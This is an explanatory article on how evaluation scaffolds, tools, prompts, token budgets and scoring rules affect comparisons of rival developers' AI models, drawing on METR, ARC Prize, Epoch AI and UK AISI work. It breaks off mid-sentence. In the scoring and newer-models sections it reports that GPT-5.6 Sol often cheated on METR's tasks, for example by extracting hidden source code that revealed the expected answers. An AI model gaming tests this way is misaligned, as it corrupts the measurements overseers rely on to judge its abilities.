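# Is one test setup fair to every AI model? Scaffolds, tools and token budgets in comparisons of rival developers' models

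## What a scaffold is and what it would mean for one to be neutral

A large language model, the kind of system behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file, run a program or look up its earlier work by itself. A scaffold (many sources say "harness") is the software around the model that makes these things possible. It builds the prompts, runs the commands the model outputs, manages how much of the earlier work stays in the model's input, and ends the run. A model working inside a scaffold is an agent. Claude Code and Codex, the coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI, are scaffolds, and so are the simpler programs that testers write for themselves.

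Several organisations outside the AI companies use scaffolds to compare models from rival developers. METR, a nonprofit, measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests models for dangerous abilities. Epoch AI, a research group, runs and collects benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Testers like these often run every developer's model in the same scaffold. This may still favour some models over others, because a scaffold consists of design decisions, and a decision that suits one model may hamper another.

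### One attempt, from task to score

Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines testing "an agent" as testing the scaffold and the model together. This involves many decisions, which a single attempt can illustrate. UK AISI publishes Inspect, a software kit for running such tests, which METR also uses. UK AISI's documentation page *ReAct Agent* describes a general-purpose agent built on a simple loop, ReAct, in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. The page's worked example is a security puzzle in which the agent has to find a string of text hidden on a Linux machine.

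The tester begins with **instructions**. In the example, the tester tells the model that it is playing a capture-the-flag game and what the string looks like. Inspect adds default instructions for the model to reason before it acts and to report its answer when it has one. The tester can replace all of this default text.

A scaffold also includes **tools**. In the example, these are a command line and a text editor. Another tester might add web search or provide no tools. For example, ARC Prize, a nonprofit that makes puzzle benchmarks for AI, leaves extra tools off unless a model's published configuration lists them.

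Then the **loop** starts. The model issues a command, the scaffold runs it and sends back the output, and the cycle repeats. Sometimes a model writes that it is about to run a command but doesn't make the tool call. Some loops end the attempt there, while Inspect's default is to send a reminder to carry on or submit an answer. A model that often announces commands without running them would lose many attempts in the first kind of loop and few in the second, while a model that never does this would score the same in both. A loop can therefore favor one model over another even if its author had neither in mind.

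Long attempts also raise the problem of **memory**. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and Inspect's agent stops by default when the window is full. The tester can instead have it discard roughly 30% of the conversation and continue, or switch on context compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the run with a summary. Compaction starts by default when the window is 90% full, according to UK AISI's *Compaction*.

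This choice can change a model's score substantially. ARC-AGI-3 is ARC Prize's set of unfamiliar puzzle games, which a model must learn to play without instructions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output. OpenAI reported no results for rivals' models under the same change, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and other models changed, or whether their ranking did.

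Running models costs money, so the tester sets a **budget** in tokens (the word fragments models read and write), steps, hours or money. Even a careful tester may give different models different budgets. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5 had 16 million. ARC Prize's written policy caps a run at $10,000, but its published runs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost between about $17,000 and $50,000.

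The tester also sets the rules for **stopping**. In Inspect, the model ends an attempt by calling a "submit" tool, and by default it may submit once. The capture-the-flag example allows three submissions, and if an answer is wrong, the model is told and keeps working. Testers who instead run the whole task several times must decide how to combine the results. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent runs, but only a 42% chance of succeeding in all three.

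The last part is **scoring**. This is simple for the hidden string, because the answer either contains it or doesn't. Other cases require judgement. Claude Fable 5 refuses some test questions, and Anthropic lets testers pass those to a second model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, but significantly lower when testers counted refusals as failures or measured the two models separately.

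An even larger effect appears in METR's (2026) evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon from the same behaviour in three ways. It is about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule, 71 hours if the cheating runs are excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of these a robust measurement.

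Together, these choices make up a test's protocol. The scaffold is the largest part, but two testers who use the same scaffold can still get different results if their budgets or scoring methods differ.

### Why outside testers use one setup

Developers publish scores for their own models, and each chooses its own protocol. In a table that R&D World (2026) compiled from company documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 83.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, "with Codex CLI", which is OpenAI's own scaffold. Anthropic's figure for Claude Fable 5 in the same row is 84.3. Because each company measured its own model, a buyer can learn almost nothing about which model is better from a difference of less than one point.

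The launch of GPT-6 Astra produced a larger mismatch. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives Astra 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, but a footnote says that Astra ran in OpenAI's scaffold. In the scaffold that ARC Prize uses for every model, Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra leads either way, but the mismatch inflated its lead over Sol from 55 points to 92. The news site TNW admitted in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had printed the 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8% without a caveat, and it named 62.7% against 7.8% as the like-for-like comparison.

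OpenAI accepts this point when it suits the purpose. In the same announcement, it compares how often different companies' models misbehave while operating a computer, and it ran them all in one generic scaffold "for a fair comparison".

Testing every model with the same scaffold rules out different software as a cause of different scores, but the scaffold may still suit some models better than others and so affect their scores.

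### Equal treatment and equal opportunity

People who call a test fair may mean equal treatment, where every model gets the same setup. Under ARC Prize's policy, the foundation tries to give all test-takers, including humans, exactly the same procedure, so that nobody benefits from extra information or strategy. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the foundation reasons that the benchmark should measure the model's intelligence, not that of the engineers who built a system around it.

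Or they may mean that the test brought every model equally close to its best. This is equal opportunity, and it may require a different setup for each model. OpenAI makes this kind of complaint about ARC-AGI-3. It trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view and sells them that way, so a scaffold that deletes the reasoning after each move puts them in a situation they weren't trained for. On this view, an identical setup can still favor some models. An identical scaffold would be neutral in both senses only if whatever it leaves out would have helped every model equally.

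Outsiders can check equal treatment if the tester publishes the configuration. Equal opportunity is much harder to verify because nobody knows the best a model can do. A tester can only keep trying setups until the scores stop improving. Uneven help from developers adds to the difficulty. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up Codex for outside assessors, and a model whose developer sends no such guide depends more on the tester's own skill. Epoch AI also warns that customising a scaffold for each model risks "hill-climbing", or adjusting the software against the test until the score goes up.

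ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result. Its standard scaffold gives all models the same minimal interface, and a second scaffold lets each model use the memory features its developer designed for it. The leaderboard labels which scaffold produced each result. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, conceded that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but he finds that acceptable as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

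### What the test is for

Which kind of fairness matters depends on what the tester wants to find out. A researcher tracking progress in AI wants to know which model is stronger when everything else is the same, and Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold usually enough for that. A company choosing a coding assistant buys a model and a scaffold as one product, so it should compare Claude in Claude Code with GPT in Codex. Neither kind of fairness matters much for that comparison, because any extra work a developer has put into its scaffold is part of what the company pays for.

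A safety tester may instead want to know the most a model could do when skilled people use it. This requires elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can, using whatever scaffold achieves that. Epoch AI likewise holds that assessing the frontier of capability requires using leading products such as Claude Code.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that readers treat the same published number as a fact about a model and as a fact about an agent, and that only the reading about the agent is well defined. They accept that a fixed scaffold yields a clean ranking of models, but say the ranking may not hold for any other scaffold.

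### Two models, two scaffolds

In a hypothetical example, model A scores 60 under scaffold 1 and 50 under scaffold 2. There are two cases to compare for model B.

| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 50 | 55 | 60 |
| Model B, uneven fit | 52 | 58 | 55 | 58 |
| Model B, even fit | 52 | 42 | 47 | 52 |

When each model works better with a different scaffold, the result depends on how the tester chooses or combines scaffolds. A tester who uses scaffold 1 reports that A leads by 8 points, 60 to 52. A tester who uses scaffold 2 reports that B leads by 8, 58 to 50. Averaging over both scaffolds gives a tie at 55, and giving each model its better scaffold puts A ahead by 2. All four results are correct. If scaffold 1 comes from A's developer and scaffold 2 from B's, then A is the better product, 60 to 58. But neither can be called the better model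 until someone specifies a scaffold or a rule for combining them. Averaging is not fully neutral either, because it depends on which scaffolds are included. Adding a third scaffold that behaves just like scaffold 1 would put A ahead by almost 3 points.

With the even fit, each model scores 10 points lower under scaffold 2, and A leads by 8 points under both scaffolds. This is a scaffold main effect, a change in score that a scaffold causes equally in all models, leaving their order unchanged. A tester who cares only about the order can ignore it.

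In the uneven case, the same switch lowers A's score by 10 points and raises B's by 6. This is a model-scaffold interaction, which means that the scaffold affects some models more than others. Its size is the amount by which the lead changes, here 16 points, because A goes from 8 points ahead of B to 8 points behind. In the even case, the interaction is zero.

An interaction can shrink a lead without reversing the order. If B scored 52 and 46, the switch would cut A's lead from 8 points to 4, and A would still be in front. The order reverses only if the interaction works against the leader and is larger than the lead. A change of scaffold can therefore most easily reverse the order of models with close scores, which are also the models people most want a test to separate.

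A tester who has only scaffold 1 sees scores of 60 and 52 in all of these cases, and can't tell whether B fits the scaffold badly or is just weaker. More runs would only make those two scores more precise. The tester would need to see how B does under another scaffold.

In ARC Prize's figures for GPT-6 Astra, the scaffold interacts with the model's reasoning setting, not with the choice between rival models. In the standard scaffold, raising Astra's reasoning effort from low to maximum lifted its score from 17.5% to 62.7%. In the scaffold with OpenAI's memory features, the same change lifted it from 98.0% to 98.6%. The second gain is small partly because no score can pass 100%. Even so, the measured benefit of extra reasoning depends heavily on the scaffold.

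### When the ability is a dangerous one

In most comparisons, a bad fit between model and scaffold is unfair to the developer, but in safety testing it can also put other people at risk. Suppose the scores of A and B measure skill at breaking into computer networks, and a government requires extra safeguards for any model that scores above 55. Under scaffold 1, model A needs the safeguards and model B, at 52, does not. But B scores 58 under scaffold 2, so testing both models in scaffold 1 made B look safer than it is.

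According to *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, UK AISI works on elicitation mainly because testers may otherwise seriously underestimate what a skilled or malicious user could get out of a model. The paper cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

The consultancy Booz Allen, which sells defences against cyberattacks, reached a similar view in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), which holds that testing models in isolation materially understates the risk. The firm had ranked 18 models by how well they carried out cyberattacks with no supporting software. According to TNW's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*, the model in 15th place rivalled the leader once it had a scaffold made for the job. The leader was scored without a scaffold, so the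 result does not establish that the order would change if every model had the same help. It still gives reason not to treat a low score without a scaffold as a sign of safety.

A scaffold that fits a model poorly lowers its score, though tests can also overstate what a model can do, as METR's 270 hours for a cheating model show. How much a safety tester should do to correct for a poor fit depends on who might get hold of the model. UK AISI notes that malicious actors differ in technical skill, expert knowledge and computing power. A plain ReAct loop may understate what a well-funded group could do with a model, but a lone amateur might not match the results of a scaffold that took specialists months to build.

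## The agent loop: METR's tests with ReAct, Triframe and developers' own scaffolds

METR makes most of its time horizon measurements with two general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. In both, the model works on a computer without human help until it submits an answer. The scaffolds differ in how often they call the model before each action. METR has also run a few models in Claude Code and Codex to find out whether a model performs better in its own developer's scaffold.

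### How the two loops choose an action

Suppose a model has to repair a program that fails one of its tests. In ReAct's simple loop, the model might run the test, read the error message and then open the file that caused the error. The scaffold calls the model once for each action and carries out whatever the model proposes.

Triframe adds a selection round before every action. An adviser looks at the work so far and suggests a strategy. Several actors then propose actions in parallel. One might rerun the test with more detailed output, another might open the file, and a third might rewrite the function straight away. Several raters, also working in parallel, compare all the proposals, and the scaffold executes only the highest-rated one. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) describes this as a plan-and-vote loop in which a single model plays every part. Triframe gives that model more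 chances to propose a good action and discard a bad one, but it adds no outside knowledge.

How much that helps depends on the model. If a model proposes a sound action 80% of the time, ReAct takes a sound action 80% of the time. With three actors whose mistakes are unrelated, at least one proposal is sound 99.2% of the time, and Triframe gets close to that figure if the raters can recognise a sound proposal. It falls back to 80% if the raters pick at random or the three actors always make the same mistake. So Triframe should help most when a model's proposals vary and the model is better at judging actions than proposing them. Two models with the same score under ReAct could easily differ in this, which is one way a model-scaffold interaction can arise.

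The extra rounds also use tokens. With one adviser, three actors and two raters, Triframe would call the model six times for each action, while ReAct would call it once. If both loops have the same token budget, Triframe may run out after fewer actions.

### How Codex and Claude Code differ

According to METR's note of 13 February 2026, Codex works much like ReAct, taking one action after another in a simple loop, though it has a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Claude Code's main agent also runs in a simple loop, but it can start subagents at any point, for instance to search a codebase or plan the next steps. Triframe, by contrast, makes its extra calls before every action.

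Both products give the model much more elaborate instructions than METR's scaffolds do, including an instruction to keep a to-do list on long tasks. Each developer has also optimised its product for its own models, and some models are trained on these scaffolds. METR has not tuned ReAct or Triframe for any one company's models.

Switching from ReAct to Claude Code therefore changes the loop, the tools and the prompts at once, so a tester can't attribute a change in score to the loop alone.

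### The February 2026 comparison

METR already had time horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and for GPT-5 in Triframe. For the February note, one of its researchers added Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. The runs used METR's usual infrastructure and ready-made versions of the two products for Inspect, with two small changes. The scaffold told the model how much of its token budget remained, and it tried again when a request to the model timed out. (One of the 69 groups of tasks in HCAST, METR's main task collection, ran without the budget messages because of a scoring problem.)

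The researcher then looked for tasks on which Claude Code or Codex did far worse than METR's scaffold and read those transcripts for technical faults. In some cases, the scoring code had rejected correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, and the researcher rescored them. Because the researcher checked only tasks on which the developers' scaffolds did far worse, any bias from this check would favour those scaffolds. The researcher also used a language model to scan every run for cheating and reviewed the flagged runs by hand.

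Neither developer's scaffold came out clearly ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%.

A bootstrap estimates how much a result depends on the particular tasks in a test. A computer draws a new set of tasks at random from the original one, so that some tasks appear twice and others drop out, and calculates both scaffolds' time horizons again. After many repetitions, it counts how often each scaffold had the longer one. The selection of tasks matters a lot here because a given model always succeeds or always fails at many of them. Of the tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third and always fails at another third, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Adding or removing a few long tasks can shift the estimate noticeably. When METR removed seven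 faulty tasks from its evaluation of a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the time horizon rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes.

For Opus 4.5, the samples split almost evenly between the two scaffolds. For GPT-5, Triframe did at least as well as Codex in 85.5% of the samples. By the usual standard, only a share below 2.5% or above 97.5% is statistically significant, so the GPT-5 result is weak evidence that Codex made the model perform worse and no evidence that it helped.

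These shares express confidence, not the size of the difference. With a share near 50%, the two scaffolds could be equally good, or either could be moderately better, with too few tasks to detect it. METR concludes that the choice "doesn't make a huge difference" for these two models, which is about as much as the data can support. A moderate difference could still matter when comparing rival models. METR's November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max considered time horizons doubling every four months or every seven. At those rates, a scaffold that doubled one model's time horizon would be equal to four to seven months of progress.

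### What went wrong in the runs

The transcripts may partly explain why more elaborate products did no better. GPT-5 in Codex often finished with a short report to a nonexistent user, offering for example to commit its changes to git, a system for recording versions of code. METR's researcher suspects that the model didn't fully realise it was in an automated test, and that the lack of dialogue made the situation unlike its training.

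Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes stuck to a plan for too long. In one run, it made a four-step plan, realised at the fourth step that the solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway. The researcher tentatively suggests that the model has a strong drive to tick items off a list and is reluctant to untick them. If so, the to-do list, meant to help with long tasks, made the model perform worse on this one.

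Another task allowed only a limited number of queries to a function. In several runs, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code used most of them in an automated script that did not print the results, so the model got no information from them. A rater who saw that script before it ran might have objected, though METR did not test this.

These are anecdotes from runs in which the developer's scaffold did badly, and the researcher presents them as qualitative impressions. But they fit METR's general explanation that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively and check in on the work. Ending with an offer to do more makes sense when a user is there to accept it, but no user is present in METR's tests.

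### Budgets and other limits of the comparison

METR gave each model the same token budget in both of its scaffolds. An equal budget could still favour one scaffold if the other needs more tokens to do the same work. To check for this, METR plotted how each agent's score rose as it used more tokens. The curve for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not levelled off as clearly as METR would have liked, so METR ran that combination again with 32 million tokens instead of 8 million. The preliminary time horizon barely changed.

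Another limitation is that the note uses plain GPT-5, which allowed a direct comparison with Triframe, instead of GPT-5-Codex, OpenAI's version of GPT-5 for coding work. METR's researcher considers it plausible that GPT-5-Codex would be much better at using Codex, but doubts that it would have more than doubled the time horizon. The note did not measure this.

The researcher also calls METR's versions of the two products "rough around the edges" and thinks small changes, such as telling the agents not to give up early, could make them moderately better. The same is probably true of ReAct and Triframe. The comparison is therefore between four scaffolds as they stood in early 2026, and how much each could improve is unknown.

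### Two models, two default scaffolds

In a footnote to the February note, METR reported preliminary measurements with the default scaffolds swapped, running Opus 4.5 in Triframe and GPT-5 in ReAct. Each model seemed to do better with its default, Opus 4.5 with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. This matters more for comparisons between rival developers' models than the note's headline result does.

| | ReAct | Triframe | Developer's own scaffold |
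|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Main measurement | Worse than ReAct (preliminary) | Claude Code: level with ReAct |
| GPT-5 | Worse than Triframe (preliminary) | Main measurement | Codex: behind Triframe, but not significantly |

METR therefore took each of these two models' main measurement from the general-purpose scaffold that seemed to suit that model better, rather than using one scaffold for both. Using ReAct for both would have improved Opus 4.5's position relative to GPT-5, and using Triframe for both would have worsened it.

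If the preliminary pattern is real, the scaffold's effect depends on the model. The note does not report that the two models switched order, and it gives no figures for the swapped runs, so readers cannot tell how much the gap changed.

According to another footnote, METR first developed Triframe for o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers. The scaffold might therefore favour OpenAI's models, which would fit GPT-5's better results with it. METR's researcher thinks Triframe suits reasoning models in general, but Opus 4.5 can also reason before it answers and did better with ReAct. Preliminary runs of two models aren't enough to show which explanation is right. Still, the scaffold's history is a good reason to test it against a simpler loop before using it for another company's model.

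METR now routinely does something like that. According to its time horizons page, it tries each new model on a small development set of tasks, chooses a suitable scaffold from a list that includes ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code and Codex, and makes changes to fix spurious failures. It then runs the model six times on each task in a separate, larger test set.

This is closer to equal opportunity than to equal treatment. Separating the development and test tasks also partly addresses the worry about hill-climbing. If METR tried four scaffolds on the test tasks and reported the best score, models would benefit from lucky runs, and a model with more scaffolds to choose from would benefit more. A lucky run on the development set might lead METR to pick the wrong scaffold, but it can't add to the final score. A small development set may still be too noisy to show which of two scaffolds is better,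 since even the full set of tasks was not enough to tell whether Claude Code or ReAct was better.

### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did worse in Codex

METR had run similar comparisons before the one in February. Its researchers tried Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 3.7 in April 2025 and later with Opus 4, and neither time saw a major improvement over their own scaffolds. They reported the most detail about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI named after its own scaffold.

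METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for this model in November 2025 using its default scaffold for long tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The estimate was below one hour in Codex. The model also seemed to do worse in a simple scaffold with automatic context compaction than in the default. METR suspects that Codex suits slightly different workflows from the ones METR's tasks need, and says it had spent much less time refining the compaction scaffold than the default one.

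METR acknowledges that, for infrastructure reasons, it did not run the alternative scaffolds on exactly the same tasks as the default one, which is a serious flaw in the comparison. It expected the task sets to be reasonably comparable but called the findings preliminary. The estimate for Codex is less than 40% of the main estimate, so the direction of the difference is more believable than its size.

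Even so, the choice of scaffold changed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's result by at least 1 hour 42 minutes, about four times the gap between that model and GPT-5. METR's figure for GPT-5 was 2 hours 17 minutes, 25 minutes less than for the newer model. A tester who ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in Codex and took GPT-5's published result from METR's scaffold would have reported that the newer model was much weaker. The launch table for GPT-6 Astra made the same error of mixing protocols, but in this case the developer's scaffold would make its model look worse. METR would have needed GPT-5's result in Codex on the same tasks to find out whether running both models in Codex would reverse their order.

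The result also weakens the argument that METR should have used GPT-5-Codex in February. A model that works well in Codex for everyday programming doesn't necessarily do better there in an automated test.

The same evaluation shows how a developer's programming interface can affect a scaffold. METR's default scaffold normally asks for several candidate replies in one request. The interface it used for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had no such option, so each action consumed more tokens. METR therefore raised the budget to 32 million tokens per attempt, the most it had ever allowed, and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. If METR had given every model the same budget, the interface might have left GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with fewer actions than its rivals, regardless of its ability.

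### How much work went into each model

Two models tested in the same scaffold may still have received different amounts of tuning. METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) to compare models as far apart as GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 on one scale. According to Starace, the paper's team spent two to three weeks of engineering time tuning scaffolds for two of the models and did lighter elicitation for the others. In the appendix on limitations, the team notes that proper elicitation can make a very large difference and treats the published time horizons as reasonable lower bounds.

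Treating the numbers as lower bounds is sensible for one model at a time, but it causes problems when ranking models. Suppose model A can do at least two-hour tasks and model B at least 90-minute tasks. A isn't necessarily better, because weeks of tuning may have brought it close to its limit while B was tuned for only an afternoon. The ranking is reliable only if both results fall short of the models' limits by similar amounts, or by little compared with the gap between the results. This hardly matters for models released several years apart, because the gap is so large, but it matters a good deal for models released in the same season.

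It may not be possible to use the same scaffold for models released years apart. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved from Vivaria, its own test software, to Inspect and re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured. One reason it left models out was that some, such as GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, would have needed significant changes to the scaffold that handles tool calls. On Vivaria, METR had mainly used Triframe and Modular, a scaffold very similar to ReAct. The new estimates mostly fell within the old confidence intervals, which is mildly reassuring about the change of software. But METR enlarged its set of tasks at the same time, so the results can't separate the effects of the two changes.

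### A test with five models in the same three scaffolds

Starace tested five models in each of three scaffolds, whereas METR's comparisons don't cover every pairing of model and scaffold. His scaffolds and tasks also differed from METR's. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. He gave them 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, with three attempts at each. The questions require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning.

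The first scaffold was ReAct. In the second, a planner divides the task into parts, an actor carries them out and a rater reviews progress. Starace originally called this design "triframe-style" but renamed it because it differs substantively from METR's scaffold, as its rater checks completed work instead of choosing between rival proposals. The third scaffold has the model write a full plan without tools and then carry it out in a fresh conversation.

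The effect of the scaffold varied significantly from model to model. After Starace excluded runs spoiled by a software defect, the gap between a model's best and worst scaffold on the harder questions was 6 percentage points for GPT-5.5, 17 for Gemini and 28 for Opus. The design with a planner, an actor and a rater beat ReAct on those questions for the Claude models, but not for Gemini or GPT-5.5. The data contradicted Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold.

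This is nearly the reverse of METR's preliminary runs, where the Claude model did better with the simple loop and the OpenAI model with the structured one. The difference may be because the models were newer, the tasks were of another kind, or Starace left the models' reasoning mode off. A model that can't reason privately before it acts may gain more from a scaffold that makes it write a plan. Together, the two results count against any general rule that Claude models do better with simple loops. Opus itself did best in ReAct on GAIA's easier questions.

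The scaffolds also differed in their tools, as Starace acknowledges. ReAct came with a web browser, while the other two had a search tool that uses each AI company's own search service where one exists. Part of the Claude models' gain could therefore come from Anthropic's search rather than the planning.

The software defect mostly interrupted Claude models in the two structured scaffolds. Counting the interrupted runs as failures halved Opus's gap on the harder questions, to 14 points. Without reading the logs, an evaluator cannot distinguish a fault that affects one company's models in some scaffolds from a poor fit between model and scaffold.

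### Do METR's scaffolds undersell some models?

Critics of METR's time horizon chart have argued that it understates what AI can do, because METR mostly uses its own plain scaffolds while professionals use Claude Code and Codex. Anthropic and OpenAI have put far more work into those products than a nonprofit could put into a test scaffold. Many programmers felt that AI became dramatically more useful during 2025, and credited these products with much of the improvement.

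METR replies that it has tried them. With five models from the two companies, it has not seen either product clearly improve a time horizon, and with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max it saw the opposite. METR's researcher adds that this isn't very surprising, because METR's tasks involve no user and probably differ somewhat from the work people do with these products.

This is a good answer to the claim that METR's chart would look very different with Claude Code and Codex, but a weaker one to the claim that the chart understates how useful these products are. A scaffold could be excellent for a programmer to work with and still be no better than ReAct when it runs without one. Neither of METR's February comparisons is a reliable guide to which product to buy.

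METR's reported tests of developers' own scaffolds also cover only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, though it has published time horizons for models from Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot, among others. These experiments therefore would not show whether a general-purpose loop understates what a Gemini or Kimi model can do.

METR's researcher expected the difference to be small for other recent models as well. That may be true on METR's tasks, but on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra did far better in the scaffold with OpenAI's memory features. ARC Prize reports that the better result also cost less, $19,000 against $26,000. Restoring information that the standard scaffold discards can help a great deal, even though a more elaborate loop may add little for a model that already has what it needs.

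### METR's tests of newer models

METR was still using ReAct in June 2026, when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model METR had run in that scaffold. METR believes that a scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the task can influence how often a model cheats. Sol's time horizon depends heavily on how METR counts cheating, so a sentence in the prompt could conceivably matter more than the design of the loop. Comparing cheating rates within ReAct at least keeps the scaffold's prompts the same.

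By then, the strongest models were becoming too capable for the test. METR warns on its time horizons page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

METR's pre-release evaluations of new models now rely on fewer, harder tasks. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September on five tasks, during ten business days of access through Anthropic's API. One was Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR (2026) also judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. It based this judgement mainly on the same speedrun and on what Anthropic told it in a questionnaire and an interview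 with a researcher.

A tester with access through a programming interface chooses the scaffold, and that choice matters more with so few tasks. A scaffold that makes a model fail one task can change a fifth of the evidence in a set of five, but barely changes the result in a suite of more than a hundred. Information from the developer can partly make up for this, because the company's own staff have seen the model work outside METR's scaffold, but a tester can't collect that information under equal conditions for every rival.

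## Tools, prompts and programming interfaces: Epoch AI's tests

METR's comparisons replaced the whole scaffold. Two models in the same scaffold can also differ in how well they use its tools, follow its prompt or work through the programming interface (API) that connects them to the tester's software. Epoch AI has examined these parts mainly on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports and similar requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a project's code and a description of the problem, edits the code, and passes if the project's tests then succeed.

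### How a tool reaches a model

With each request, the scaffold sends the model a list of tools, with each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the arguments it accepts. To use a tool, the model writes the tool's name and arguments in a fixed format. In an example from OpenAI's article *Why we built the Responses API* (Coffey and Mital, 2025), a model calls "get_weather" with the location "New York, NY" and the unit "f". The scaffold runs the matching program and sends back text, which is the only information the model receives about the result.

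A mismatch at any of these steps can lower a model's score. If the model writes "city" where the tool expects "location", it gets an error instead of a forecast. If the error message is vague, the model may repeat the mistake until its budget runs out. OpenAI's *Apply Patch*, the documentation for its file-editing tool, therefore tells developers to return an informative message whenever an edit fails.

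How the scaffold sends the list of tools to the model also affects scores. In its prompting guide for GPT-4.1, OpenAI reports a 2% higher pass rate on SWE-bench Verified when developers used the API's dedicated field for tools instead of pasting the tool descriptions into the prompt. OpenAI had trained the model on the dedicated field.

Epoch's first version of the test, which borrowed its tools from a scaffold called SWE-Agent, had a more serious mismatch. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Epoch's review of the benchmark, Brand and Denain (2025) report that some models often could not call these tools at all, and so failed the task whether or not they could have fixed the bug.

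### Three ways to edit a file

Suppose a model has to change "if count > 10" to "if count >= 10". On a plain command line, it can write a search-and-replace command, usually with sed. Models write such commands well, but sed changes every matching line and gives no error if no line matches, so a model can easily miss a failed edit.

A generic editor, like the one in Claude Code, takes the old text and the new text. It rejects the edit if the old text appears more than once or differs from the file by even a single space. This prevents accidental changes, but the model has to copy the old text exactly.

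OpenAI's apply_patch, which Codex uses, takes a block of text that names the file, quotes some of the surrounding lines and marks each line to remove or add. One patch can make several changes, but it has to follow OpenAI's own format.

In *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (2026), the programmer _can1357 compared three editing tools on 16 models: OpenAI-style patches, exact replacement, and the programmer's own format, which labels each line with a short code. The models had to repair 180 small bugs planted in files from React, a web programming library, with three runs per bug. Patches failed 50.7% of the time for xAI's Grok 4 and 46.2% for GLM-4.7, a Chinese model. Grok Code Fast 1 repaired 6.7% of the bugs with patches, the worst tool, and 68.3% after a switch to another.

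The tester invented the winning format, and the tasks mostly required undoing a small change, so they measured mechanical editing more than programming skill. But the results show that an unfamiliar format can hide almost all of a model's ability. The gaps between models must also have changed a lot, since no other model is reported to have gained as much as Grok Code Fast 1. The post does not cover how the order of the 16 models changed.

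A tester can check for this problem by counting malformed edits separately, as Aider, an open-source coding assistant, did on its 2025 leaderboard. OpenAI's o3 solved 79.6% of the tasks, and its edits were well formed in 95.1% of cases. When o3 only planned the changes and GPT-4.1 wrote the edits, the share of well-formed edits rose to 100% and the share of tasks solved rose to 82.7%. The gain of seven tasks out of 225 could be luck, but either way the format could have lowered o3's score only slightly.

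Leaving out special tools altogether doesn't guarantee neutrality. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, runs every model in Terminus-2, a scaffold with only a command line. To check this setup, it also ran OpenAI's models in Codex. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* gives these results on a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified:

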